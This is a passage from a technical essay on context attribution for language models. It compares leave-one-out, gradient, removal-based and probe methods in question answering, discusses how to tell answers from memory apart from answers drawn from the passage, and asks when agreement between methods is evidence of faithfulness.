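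To fix this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same share π of the tokens. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 tokens out of three on average. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 tokens on average and leave the ranking unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test with π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

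This is an improvement, but it doesn't make the inputs more natural. Huang and Chan acknowledge that texts with zeroed embeddings may still differ from the model's normal inputs.

### Results on two sets of questions

Two of their five datasets involve question answering. BoolQ asks yes/no questions, which the model answers with the single word "true" or "false". TellMeWhy asks why something happened in a short story, and the model answers in free-form text.

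The removal-based methods in the table closely resemble leave-one-out. Value Zeroing sets the internal vectors of one token at a time to zero and measures the effect. ReAGent uses a second model, RoBERTa, to replace tokens with plausible alternatives. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Test | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-ELLM | Value Zeroing | ReAGent | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
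| BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B, π-Soft-NS | 0.384 | 0.357 | 0.345 | 0.342 | 0.310 | 0.291 |
| BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B, π-Soft-NC | 2.221 | 2.153 | 2.398 | 1.557 | 1.901 | 1.888 |
| BoolQ, Mistral-7B, π-Soft-NS | 0.356 | 0.352 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.407 | 0.312 |
| BoolQ, Mistral-7B, π-Soft-NC | 0.498 | 0.474 | 0.497 | 0.468 | 0.475 | 0.403 |
| TellMeWhy, Llama-3.1-8B, π-Soft-NS | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.453 | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.392 |
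| TellMeWhy, Llama-3.1-8B, π-Soft-NC | 0.749 | 0.693 | 0.649 | 0.736 | 0.542 | 0.622 |
| TellMeWhy, Mistral-7B, π-Soft-NS | 0.486 | 0.485 | 0.465 | 0.491 | 0.463 | 0.384 |
| TellMeWhy, Mistral-7B, π-Soft-NC | 0.608 | 0.564 | 0.593 | 0.632 | 0.570 | 0.592 |

The plain gradient beat Value Zeroing in five of the eight tests and ReAGent in seven. Many of the gaps are small, and Huang and Chan's settings put two of the other methods at a disadvantage. They ran ReAGent with reduced settings to save time, and integrated gradients with 16 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed.

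Grad-ELLM beat the plain gradient in only two of the eight cases. Huang and Chan emphasise that it had the best average π-Soft-NC over all five datasets, but with Llama this depends on BoolQ, where the values are several times as large as elsewhere. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average with Llama falls behind those of Value Zeroing and raw attention. Huang and Chan also tuned Grad-ELLM's number of layers for each dataset and model, picking whichever number did best on the same measures, whereas nearly all the other methods ran with default settings.

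The BoolQ values for Llama are also odd. A π-Soft-NC above 1 means that removing some of the tokens moved the output further from the original than zeroing all of them did. Random scores also beat Value Zeroing in this test. The measure may partly reflect how much mixing zeroed embeddings with real ones disrupts the model.

A simpler test in the same paper is more informative. Huang and Chan removed tokens in order of score, 5% at a time, and recorded how readily the answer changed. They also started with no tokens and added them back in the same order. A good method gives a high result for deletion, because the answer changes early, and a low result for insertion, because the original answer returns early.

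| Dataset and model | Deletion, plain gradient | Deletion, Value Zeroing | Insertion, plain gradient | Insertion, Value Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.168 | 0.262 | 0.136 | 0.083 |
| SST, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.274 | 0.346 | 0.222 | 0.175 |
| BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.296 | 0.249 | 0.100 | 0.190 |
| IMDB, Mistral-7B | 0.190 | 0.242 | 0.106 | 0.097 |
| SST, Mistral-7B | 0.283 | 0.349 | 0.209 | 0.190 |
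| BoolQ, Mistral-7B | 0.306 | 0.258 | 0.104 | 0.197 |

Value Zeroing did best in every comparison on film reviews, as did the plain gradient on BoolQ. Since removal tests tend to favour removal-based methods, the BoolQ result is good evidence for gradients. As in the Recursive ROAR experiments, the results for film reviews didn't hold for question answering.

The result has limits. Value Zeroing works on internal vectors, so leave-one-out on the tokens themselves might have done better. The prompt also contained the question and an instruction to reply only "true" or "false". If the test removed words from these as well as from the passage, a method could do well by ranking them highly, because the model may be unable to do the task without them. Such a ranking would be faithful to the model but would do little to show which part of the passage it relied on.

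This result also doesn't contradict the ContextCite experiments. Removing one token from a long passage often has almost no effect, so small fluctuations can decide a removal-based ranking. Removing a whole sentence has a larger effect, which is easier to measure, while using gradients for sentences adds the problem of combining many token scores into one sentence score.

### Models with public weights

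Computing gradients requires a model's weights, so all these comparisons used models with public weights. This doesn't bias the results for those models, but closed models may behave differently. Size alone doesn't seem to reverse the results. ContextCite still outperformed the methods it was compared with on Llama-3-70B, and with Llama-3.1-70B the plain gradient beat Value Zeroing in all four of Huang and Chan's π-Soft tests on BoolQ and TellMeWhy.

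A bigger difference may be that many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. If we remove a sentence from the text but keep that reasoning, the answer may hardly change, even if the reasoning depended heavily on the sentence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* therefore tests attribution to a model's earlier reasoning as well as to the text it was given. We can't tell from the short answers in HotpotQA, TyDi QA and BoolQ which method handles this better.

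## What do the scores mean when the model could have answered from memory?

If a model can answer a question from memory, a leave-one-out score near zero shows that the answer doesn't depend on the passage, but not whether the model used the passage when it was present.

Suppose a model saw the release dates of both films many times in training. It gives The Mask of Fu Manchu a probability of 0.90 with the full text and 0.88 without the sentence with the 1932 date. That sentence's leave-one-out score is log 0.90 − log 0.88, or about 0.02.

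Two different models could produce this score. One ignores the text and answers from memory. The other takes the date from the text and uses memory only when the sentence is missing. Removing the sentence wouldn't change either model's answer, even though the second model took its answer from that sentence when it was present.

Researchers disagree about what the score should be when the model could have answered from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold that if a model states something it learned in pre-training, an attribution method should not attribute the statement to any part of the text. By this standard, the score of 0.02 is faithful for the model that answers from memory.

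*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* treats low scores of this kind as a failure. In its example, a passage correctly states that the command df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library for tables of data. The model may already know this, so the passage gets a low score, and a system that relies on the scores may discard the evidence a programmer needs to check the answer. The researchers therefore want a high score for any passage with information that helps answer the question, even if the model has the same information in its weights.

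That is reasonable to want from a citation, but it is closer to the corroborative relation than the contributive one. The reader is the harder case because there the passage did produce the answer, and leave-one-out misses its contribution.

### Memory has no baseline

Gradient methods don't obviously do better. When either of two sentences was enough for the answer, integrated gradients gave each of them 0.5, while leave-one-out gave them nothing. We might hope for the same result when the second source is the model's memory. Let x be 1 if the sentence is present and m be 1 if the model remembers the fact:

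f = x + m − xm

When the model knows the answer from memory (m = 1), its confidence f is 1 whatever x is. The slope with respect to x is 1 − m, which is zero along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives the sentence a score of 0. If the answer were in two sentences instead, the path could start from an input without either, but no baseline input removes what the model has learned. Completeness also implies that if the model is equally confident without the text, the scores for the text must add up to zero.

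The gradient norm could in principle distinguish the two models, because it reflects sensitivity to changes in an embedding in any direction. Moving the embedding of "1932" towards that of "2010" might lower the probability of the reader's answer without changing the recaller's. But the norm may also be small just because the model is confident.

### Teaching a model some of the facts

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests attribution methods on known and unknown facts, using multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and two collections of documents. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on one collection and withheld the other. For each question, they chose three relevant passages from each collection, shuffled them and had GPT-4o join them into a single document. They labelled passages from the training collection "memory" and the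 others "context". When the models answered without any passages, fine-tuning raised their accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

None of the four attribution methods tested uses gradients. ContextCite, TracLLM and AttriBoT (the fast version of leave-one-out) measure how the log-probability of the response changes depending on which parts of the text are present. TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the response with those for the text.

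The researchers needed a rule to turn these methods' scores into labels. For AttriBoT, a passage counts as context if its share of the total positive score is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages, and as memory otherwise. Suppose six passages score 0.03, 0.02, 0.005, 0.005, 0 and 0, so the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The first two have shares of 50% and 33%, so they count as context, and the other four count as memory.

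Multiplying every score by a hundred would not change the labels. The rule therefore ignores the size of the scores, even though small scores are the best sign that a model barely needed the text.

The rule for ContextCite does take into account how well the model answers without the text, a number p between 0 and 1. If s is a passage's score divided by the highest score, the passage counts as context when s is positive and

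s ≥ p(1 − s), or equivalently s ≥ p / (1 + p)

When p is 1, a passage counts as context if its score is at least half of the highest score. The top passage therefore always counts if its score is positive, even if the model could certainly have answered without it.

With these rules, about half of the labels were correct for every method and model, which is what random guessing would achieve. The best result was 52%, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, the scores did no better than chance at any cut-off, so the rules are not the only problem.

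The labels record which collection a passage came from, but the model may not have used the passage at all. The researchers kept only questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the original model, answered correctly without any text, so the fine-tuned model could have answered all of them from memory. A faithful method might then give all six passages a score of zero. The rule would label all six "memory", and three of those labels would be wrong, so a method could perform at chance on this test even if its scores were perfectly accurate.

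The study also compares each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, using an overlap measure that gives more weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical rankings. AttriBoT's overlap was between 0.34 and 0.47, depending on the model, and no method exceeded 0.56. The scores of the three methods based on log-probability generally fell after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's hardly changed. The researchers count unstable rankings as a fault because they believe a passage that contributes to an answer does so regardless of what the model has learned. I think this is a mistake, because fine-tuning made the model depend less on the text, and a measure of dependence should reflect that.

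### Changing the passage instead of deleting it

Abbas and colleagues label claims by replacing a value in the passages with a false one and checking what the model writes. Qwen2.5-7B repeated 1967 when the passages gave that as the year the first iPhone came out, so that claim counts as coming from the context. The model still wrote 1037 for the start of the Seljuk Empire when the passages said 1866, so that claim counts as coming from memory.

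Changing 1932 to 2010 would separate our two models, because the reader will name Blind Shaft and the recaller will still name The Mask of Fu Manchu. If we delete the date instead, both could give the same answer.

Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory by this test. Abbas and colleagues use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well attribution scores identify those claims. AUROC is the probability that a method correctly orders a randomly chosen pair of claims, one from memory and one from the context.

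Suppose that two memory claims have leave-one-out scores of 0.1 and 0.4, and three context claims have scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2. A low score should indicate memory. Of the six pairs of one memory claim and one context claim, only 0.4 with 0.3 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, highest-scored passage | 0.541 | 0.667 |
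| Removing the whole context | 0.619 | 0.751 |
| Removing the whole context, measured only at the disputed value | 0.697 | 0.877 |
| Checking whether a passage supports the claim | 0.452 | 0.553 |

Removing all the passages probably works better than removing one because it also removes any others that contain the same value, leaving memory as the only source. Measuring the effect at the disputed value helps because averaging over a whole sentence dilutes it.

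ContextCite, which uses random removals, did no better than leave-one-out. Abbas and colleagues ran it only on Qwen2.5-7B, where its AUROC was 0.507 (95% interval 0.413 to 0.605, which includes chance). Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims. Only 35 of this model's claims came from memory, so the difference means little.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B support the view of Abbas and colleagues that deletion doesn't measure where a claim came from. The model could produce the original value without any text for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of them, so it usually took its answer from the passage even when it knew the answer already. A small leave-one-out score for such a claim would correctly show that the model didn't need the passage, but would wrongly suggest that the answer didn't come from it.

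The labels have their own weakness, because a model may read a passage and reject a value that looks absurd. The share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims that counted as coming from memory was 4.6% when the false dates were two to five years from the truth, and 16.3% when they were 120 to 200 years away. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that some of these answers may have come from the unedited passage.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

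Wallat and colleagues consider even a correct citation unfaithful if the document had no causal effect on the statement. They say a model that answers from memory should either cite itself or leave the citation out.

Abbas and colleagues found that the four models they tested with at least 3 billion parameters gave citations for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the context. Checking whether a passage supported the claim was almost useless for identifying the claims from memory, even though the edited passages no longer contained the value claimed.

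Wallat and colleagues say that if someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it in another way, for example from memory. So although a faithful citation requires a causal effect, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful. To judge that, we would need to know how the model reached the answer before and after the change, and deleting or substituting text doesn't show that directly.

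Even the best signal in the table is too weak to correct citations automatically. Because claims from memory are rare, at most 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, and the rest were false alarms.

### Evidence from inside the model

Abbas and colleagues found that, when measured with the context present, neither the log-probability of the disputed value nor the model's uncertainty about it carried usable information about where the value came from. They didn't test any gradient method. A plain gradient is also computed with the context present, but it is a different quantity and might carry information that the other two lack.

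In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish Wikipedia passages that models had probably seen in training from passages they had not. Gradient norm did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500, while two methods that use attention and internal vectors averaged 0.818 and 0.859.

This is weak evidence against gradient explanations. Yu and colleagues stress that a model that saw a passage in training could answer from memory but may not have done so, so their test doesn't establish which source the model used. The "unseen" label is also doubtful, because those passages date from after February 2018 and models released in 2024 may well have trained on them.

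High attention to a passage doesn't show that the model took its answer from it, either. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) examined cases where the text contained an altered answer but the model answered from memory. An attention head that normally locates the answer in the text still attended strongly to the altered words.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, train a classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal vectors whether an answer came from memory or from the text it was given. They build examples in which only one source is available. If the model can recall a name without the Wikipedia passage that mentions it, they delete the name from the passage, so the model has to use memory. If it can't, they leave the name in, so the model has to read it.

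On new examples of this kind from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probes scored up to 0.96 in macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms for both origins. Classifiers that saw only the passage's words scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some, but not most, of the probes' success.

A more serious worry is that the probe may detect whether the answer appears in the text rather than where the model got it, since the two always coincide in its training examples. Brink and colleagues checked this by giving Llama-3.1-8B questions it could answer from memory, along with unrelated text that happened to contain the answer. Their main probe's accuracy fell to 72%, well above chance but far below its usual level.

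When the model could have answered from either memory or the passage, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. We don't know where these answers really came from, and the probe may partly be reacting to the answer appearing in the text. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-7B followed an edited passage for 191 of 220 claims (87%), even though the original value was in its memory. The two experiments used different questions and methods, so the close match is partly luck, but both suggest that models often use a relevant passage even when they could answer without it.

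A probe could help to interpret leave-one-out or gradient scores, but it can't replace either method because it doesn't identify which sentence the model used. If every sentence has a leave-one-out score near zero and a reliable probe indicates memory, the model probably behaved like the recaller. If the probe indicates the context, the model probably read the text but didn't need it.

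## Does agreement between the two methods show that either is right?

Agreement between leave-one-out and a gradient method is strong evidence that both are right only if the two tend to go wrong for different reasons. They share several causes of error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How researchers measure agreement

Most comparisons look at how two methods rank the sources. To compute Kendall's tau, we take every pair of sources and check whether both methods put the pair in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order, D pairs are in opposite orders and there are n sources, then

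τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated rankings. In the invented example with three words, the gradient norm ranked them "1932", "2003", "earlier", while gradient times input ranked them "earlier", "1932", "2003". The two methods agree on the order of "1932" and "2003" but disagree on the other two pairs, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

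Top-k overlap is simpler. It is the share of the k highest-scored sources that two methods have in common, whatever their order.

Tau gives every pair of tokens the same weight, which distorts it for long inputs. Suppose two methods score the sixty tokens of our film example. Both rank the same three tokens highest, in the same order, and give the other 57 scores close to zero, in an order that is only noise. Of the 1,770 pairs of tokens, 1,596 contain two unimportant tokens, and the agreements and disagreements among those pairs cancel out on average. The methods agree on the remaining 174, so tau is about 174/1,770, or 0.10, although the two heat-maps would look the same.

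Exact zeros can instead make two methods seem to agree more than they do. Suppose both methods give non-zero scores to the same ten sources out of a hundred, rank those ten in unrelated orders and leave the other ninety tied at zero. Spearman's rank correlation, which the LDS also uses, is then about 0.996, almost entirely because both methods rank the same ten sources above the other ninety. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) leaves zero-weighted sources out of its comparison to prevent this.

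Top-k overlap avoids both problems, but it requires choosing k, and chance produces more overlap in short texts. If two methods each picked four tokens at random, they would share an average of two in an eight-token text but only 0.27 in a sixty-token text.

### Attention against gradients and leave-one-out

The argument about agreement began with attention weights, which many researchers had presented as explanations, assuming that a model relies on the words it attends to. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful weights should correlate with other measures of importance, so they compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out.

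Their main models were LSTMs with a single attention layer, not transformers. Their gradient score was the absolute value of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights held fixed. For leave-one-out, they deleted each word in turn and measured how much the probabilities of all the possible answers changed. Four of their datasets involve question answering: the three bAbI sets and CNN, in which the model fills a blank in a sentence about a news article. The table gives the average tau between attention and each of the other scores.

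| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy of the LSTM | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 761 | 64% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI-1 | 8 | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI-2 | 67 | 48% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI-3 | 421 | 62% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The correlations for the LSTM are weak. On CNN, the correlation with leave-one-out was still statistically significant for 95% of the examples, but in texts that long even a tau of 0.16 is easy to detect.

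The last column comes from a much simpler model that takes a weighted average of the words without first mixing information between them. Attention agreed with gradients far better in this model. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM lowers the agreement, because its attention weights apply to vectors that already contain information from many words, while the heatmap assigns each weight to one word. However, the simpler model was markedly worse at question answering.

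Jain and Wallace also found that leave-one-out and gradients agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. They used this to answer the objection that unimportant words add noise to tau, because that noise should have lowered the agreement between leave-one-out and gradients just as much.

This reply is reasonable but not decisive. Leave-one-out and gradient times input both estimate how the output changes when a word changes. If the model is nearly linear in the unimportant words, the two methods will rank even those words similarly, while attention will rank them differently. Leave-one-out and gradients would then have a higher tau with each other than with attention, even if all three methods found the same important words.

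Jain and Wallace warned against treating either gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, but thought that attention's consistently poor agreement with both should still make people hesitate to rely on attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on what we mean by an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input tokens should use attention at all, when other methods exist for that purpose.

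### Agreement becomes a test

Other researchers used the same test without the warning. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples. Mohankumar and colleagues changed how an LSTM is trained and offered the higher correlation between its attention weights and integrated gradients as evidence of better explanations. Abnar and Zuidema supported a new way of combining a transformer's attention weights by showing that the results correlated better with the effects of removing words.

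Neely and colleagues asked whether the established methods could pass the same test. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a baseline back through the network), and two approximations of SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. They used an LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with two datasets of film reviews and three of paired texts. The model has to compare the texts in each pair, a task closer to question answering.

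The table gives the average tau for two of the comparisons. The comparison between LIME and integrated gradients is closest to our question, because LIME removes words and integrated gradients uses gradients.

| Dataset | LIME and integrated gradients, LSTM | LIME and integrated gradients, DistilBERT | Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, LSTM | Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (reviews) | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
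| SST-2 (reviews) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| MNLI (pairs) | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Quora (pairs) | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| SNLI (pairs) | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Agreement was fairly high only for the LSTM on film reviews. With DistilBERT, it was low everywhere except between each SHAP approximation and the method it builds on. If established methods disagree with one another, then disagreement with them is not a problem specific to attention.

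Some of this disagreement probably comes from how carefully the researchers ran each method. In *Order in the Court*, an earlier version of the study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) ran LIME with only 250 random removals per text. The 2022 version used 1,000, and LIME's agreement with integrated gradients on DistilBERT rose on all five datasets. On SNLI, for example, it rose from 0.06 to 0.15. The correlations between attention and integrated gradients are the same in both versions, so the change must come from LIME.

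Neely and colleagues also object that tau can be low when two explanations look alike. For one film review, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau was 0.01. Our sixty-token example shows the same distortion.

Their more fundamental objection is that there may be no single correct ranking. A ranking describes only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings could be faithful. If two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, it isn't clear which word should rank higher. Similarly, a model that compares the years "1932" and "2003" needs both, so two methods might rank them in opposite orders without either being wrong.

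Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate attention. They recommend instead trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match human intuition. Dropping agreement is good advice, but relying on human intuition replaces a weak test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against confusing the two.

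Madsen and colleagues, in their work on Recursive ROAR, reject the test for a simpler reason: the methods being compared may not be faithful themselves, so neither a correlation nor the lack of one is evidence about faithfulness. This goes too far, because agreement between two unreliable methods can still support both if their errors are independent.

### The case for a limited use

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, argue, roughly, that agreement between attribution methods can serve as a proxy for faithfulness. They compare this to science, where a finding is more likely to be true if researchers reach it by different means. On this view, if one method disagrees with most of the others, the majority is more likely to be right.

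One study tested six methods on a DistilBERT model that judges pairs of sentences. Some of the disagreement between the methods was grammatical. In a phrase such as "the ships", the plain gradient almost always picked the noun, while gradient times input picked "the" nearly half the time. When the two methods pick different words in the same phrase, a count of shared tokens treats this as complete disagreement, although both picked the same phrase.

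Kamp and colleagues therefore also counted agreement on syntactic spans, which are short phrases such as "the ships" or "are unloading". For two methods that each select k items and share t of them, their measure is

agreement = k / (2k − t)

which is 0.5 if they share nothing and 1 if they share everything. Average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans. Kamp and colleagues estimated that chance alone would give 0.54 and 0.57, so the methods seem to agree better on phrases than on tokens.

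But these estimates of chance assume that each method selects four tokens. The agreement scores come from a procedure that lets the number vary, and for some methods it selected about seven. Kamp and colleagues also report a better matched comparison, between each method's scores and a shuffled version of them. Average agreement was about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans. Measured against these averages, agreement between the methods is only about 0.03 above chance for both tokens and spans, so spans no longer have an advantage.

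Kamp and colleagues speculate that gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the less faithful of the six methods, because these two agreed least with the others and often did no better than their own shuffled scores. This is weak evidence, because both did better than their shuffled scores when the selection procedure ignored negative scores.

A majority vote among methods also means little if some of them are closely related. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both work by removing words, had the highest agreement of any pair, 0.78 on tokens. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that some methods may correlate by design, and that it is hard to assemble a representative set. The plain gradient's highest agreement, 0.68, was with one of these two removal-based methods. That may be the most interesting result, because gradients and word removal work differently.

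### How much should agreement raise our confidence?

Suppose one of 50 tokens matters most to a model's answer, and each of two methods ranks it first 60% of the time. When a method is wrong, the token it ranks first is equally likely to be any of the other 49.

If the errors are independent, both methods pick the right token 36% of the time and both pick a wrong one 16% of the time. When both are wrong, they have a 1 in 49 chance of picking the same token, so they agree on a wrong token about 0.3% of the time. The probability that they are right when they agree is therefore 0.36/(0.36 + 0.003), or about 99%.

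Now suppose that half of the time a shared cause makes both methods pick the same token, right or wrong, and that their errors are independent the other half. They agree on the right token with probability 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.48, and on a wrong one with probability 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.003, or about 0.20. When they agree, they are now right about 70% of the time.

| Errors | How often the methods agree | How often they are right when they agree |
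|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 99% |
| Shared half of the time | 68% | 70% |
| Always shared | 100% | 60% |

In this example, the more often the two methods agree, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides that either is right, and if they always agree, using both provides no more evidence than using one.

Neely and colleagues considered in 2021 whether methods that agree might be "harmonious in their error". They thought this unlikely if most possible rankings are wrong, because methods with mostly unrelated algorithms would rarely produce the same wrong one. The first row of the table shows this case, which depends on the errors being unrelated as well as the algorithms. Even independent errors can coincide if both methods are especially likely to pick a particular wrong token. If half of each method's wrong picks fall on the same token, the 99% drops to about 90%.

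### Errors that both methods share

Leave-one-out and gradient methods can share an error because they explain the same target score. For example, if both explain the start logit of "The Mask of Fu Manchu", both may rank "film" above "earlier". They would be right about the logit, but their agreement would mislead anyone who wanted to know which word led the model to choose one title over the other.

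Xie and Al-Moubayed split an internal vector of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, into features and trained small classifiers on these features to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They explained the classifiers' decisions with gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP, using the same target score for all three. For a non-linear classifier, the rank correlations between the methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

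To check the scores, they increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The correlation between the scores and the size of these changes was only 0.20 to 0.28. When they took the direction of the changes into account, it was between −0.16 and −0.03, and none of these values was statistically significant.

With a linear classifier, the three methods agreed perfectly because their scores are algebraically identical. Yet the correlations were only 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction.

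Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness to causal effects. Their experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that the methods explained the classifiers badly. In the linear case, the scores described the classifier exactly. They were a poor guide to GPT-2 because all three methods explained a different number from the one the test measured. The experiment also used only one small model, did not test question answering, and did not include leave-one-out on input words.

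A shared baseline can also lead both methods to the same error. If leave-one-out and integrated gradients both use the mask token as the baseline, and the model can guess the masked date, both may give "1932" a low score. The gradient norm doesn't use a baseline, so it can't share this error.

With the same baseline, leave-one-out and gradient times input also share their first-order behaviour and differ only because of curvature. Close agreement therefore suggests that the curvature is small, and that the gradient can stand in for leave-one-out with much less computation. But agreement doesn't show that either score is right. For example, both methods can give zero to each of two duplicate sentences, even if the model needs one of them to answer the question.

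The two methods share only some causes of error. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* traces the failures of gradient methods to local sensitivity and those of removal-based methods to out-of-distribution baselines. If leave-one-out and the plain gradient both rank "1932" first, the gap left by the missing date is probably not the only reason for its high leave-one-out score, because the gradient is computed with the date in place. Agreement is therefore fair evidence against errors that only one method makes.

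### What disagreement shows

If two methods are meant to measure the same thing but give different rankings, at most one ranking can be right. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, for example, approximate the same quantity, so with the same baseline and no approximation error they would agree perfectly. On DistilBERT, their tau was between 0.04 and 0.18. Some of this disagreement may be noise among unimportant tokens, but it is unlikely that both approximations were accurate.

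Disagreement doesn't tell us which method is wrong. When the two methods in the 50-token example pick different tokens, each has about a 38% chance of being right, and there is about a 25% chance that both are wrong. Those figures are the same whether the errors are independent or shared half the time, because the methods can only disagree when the shared cause is absent. *AttributionLab* (2023) found that attribution methods disagreed even in artificial settings where the researchers knew which features mattered, so disagreement doesn't always mean that there is no correct answer.

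Leave-one-out and gradient methods are often meant to measure different things, so their scores can differ and both be accurate. When a passage contains the same sentence twice, leave-one-out can give a copy a score of zero because removing it leaves the other in place, while integrated gradients can give the same copy 0.5 because it divides the sentences' combined effect between them.

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) defines a method as qualitatively faithful if its scores correctly show whether each feature has a positive or negative effect on the output. The paper proves that, for classifiers with smooth outputs and continuous inputs, every such method must be qualitatively equivalent to gradient scores. Under that definition, a method that disagreed with the gradient about the direction of a feature's effect would be wrong. The theorem doesn't settle disputes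 about text, however, because a token such as "1932" can't be changed by a tiny amount, and deleting it is a large change that can have the opposite effect from a small one.

Tests of faithfulness can also disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that two such tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

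To see how, suppose our text contains three more sentences. Sentence A states that The Mask of Fu Manchu is the earlier film. Another sentence wrongly dates Blind Shaft to 1903, and sentence B corrects the date. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 with the full text, and the table shows invented probabilities for the altered texts.

| Explanation | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
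|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Sentence B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Comprehensiveness favours B, because the model answers incorrectly without the correction. Sufficiency, for which lower is better, favours A, because A is nearly enough by itself. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such tests rest on different assumptions about what an explanation means, which comparisons are relevant to that meaning and how to combine the results. They think the setting in which people use an explanation should decide these questions. On this view, we should ask what readers are supposed to learn from each score before asking whether leave-one-out or the gradient is wrong.

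### Checks with different errors

Agreement between two methods is most informative when they fail for different reasons. If leave-one-out and a gradient method both rank "1932" first, another gradient method with the same target score and baseline adds little evidence. Changing the date to 2010 and checking whether the model now names Blind Shaft adds more, because this edit leaves no gap in the text, needs no baseline and doesn't depend on the gradient at the original input.

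In the earlier case of 50 tokens and half-shared errors, when the methods agreed, they were right about 70% of the time. Suppose that editing the chosen token changes the answer 90% of the time if that token really matters most, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The probability that the methods picked the right token then rises from 70% to about 91% if the answer changes, and falls to about 23% if it doesn't.

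Changing the words that an explanation marks as important can show that methods from different families agree on the wrong words. In the "documentary" example from Ye and colleagues, integrated gradients and DiffMask agreed on the important words, but changing those words did not change the model's answer. The alignment score of Ray Choudhury and colleagues also doesn't depend on agreement between methods, because it compares each method with a word that the researchers know decided the answer.

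If we can't make a suitable edit, it still helps to vary the choices that both methods share. We can recompute both sets of scores with a different baseline, or explain the difference between the two titles' logits instead of one title's logit. If the methods agree only under one baseline or one target score, that choice may have produced the agreement.
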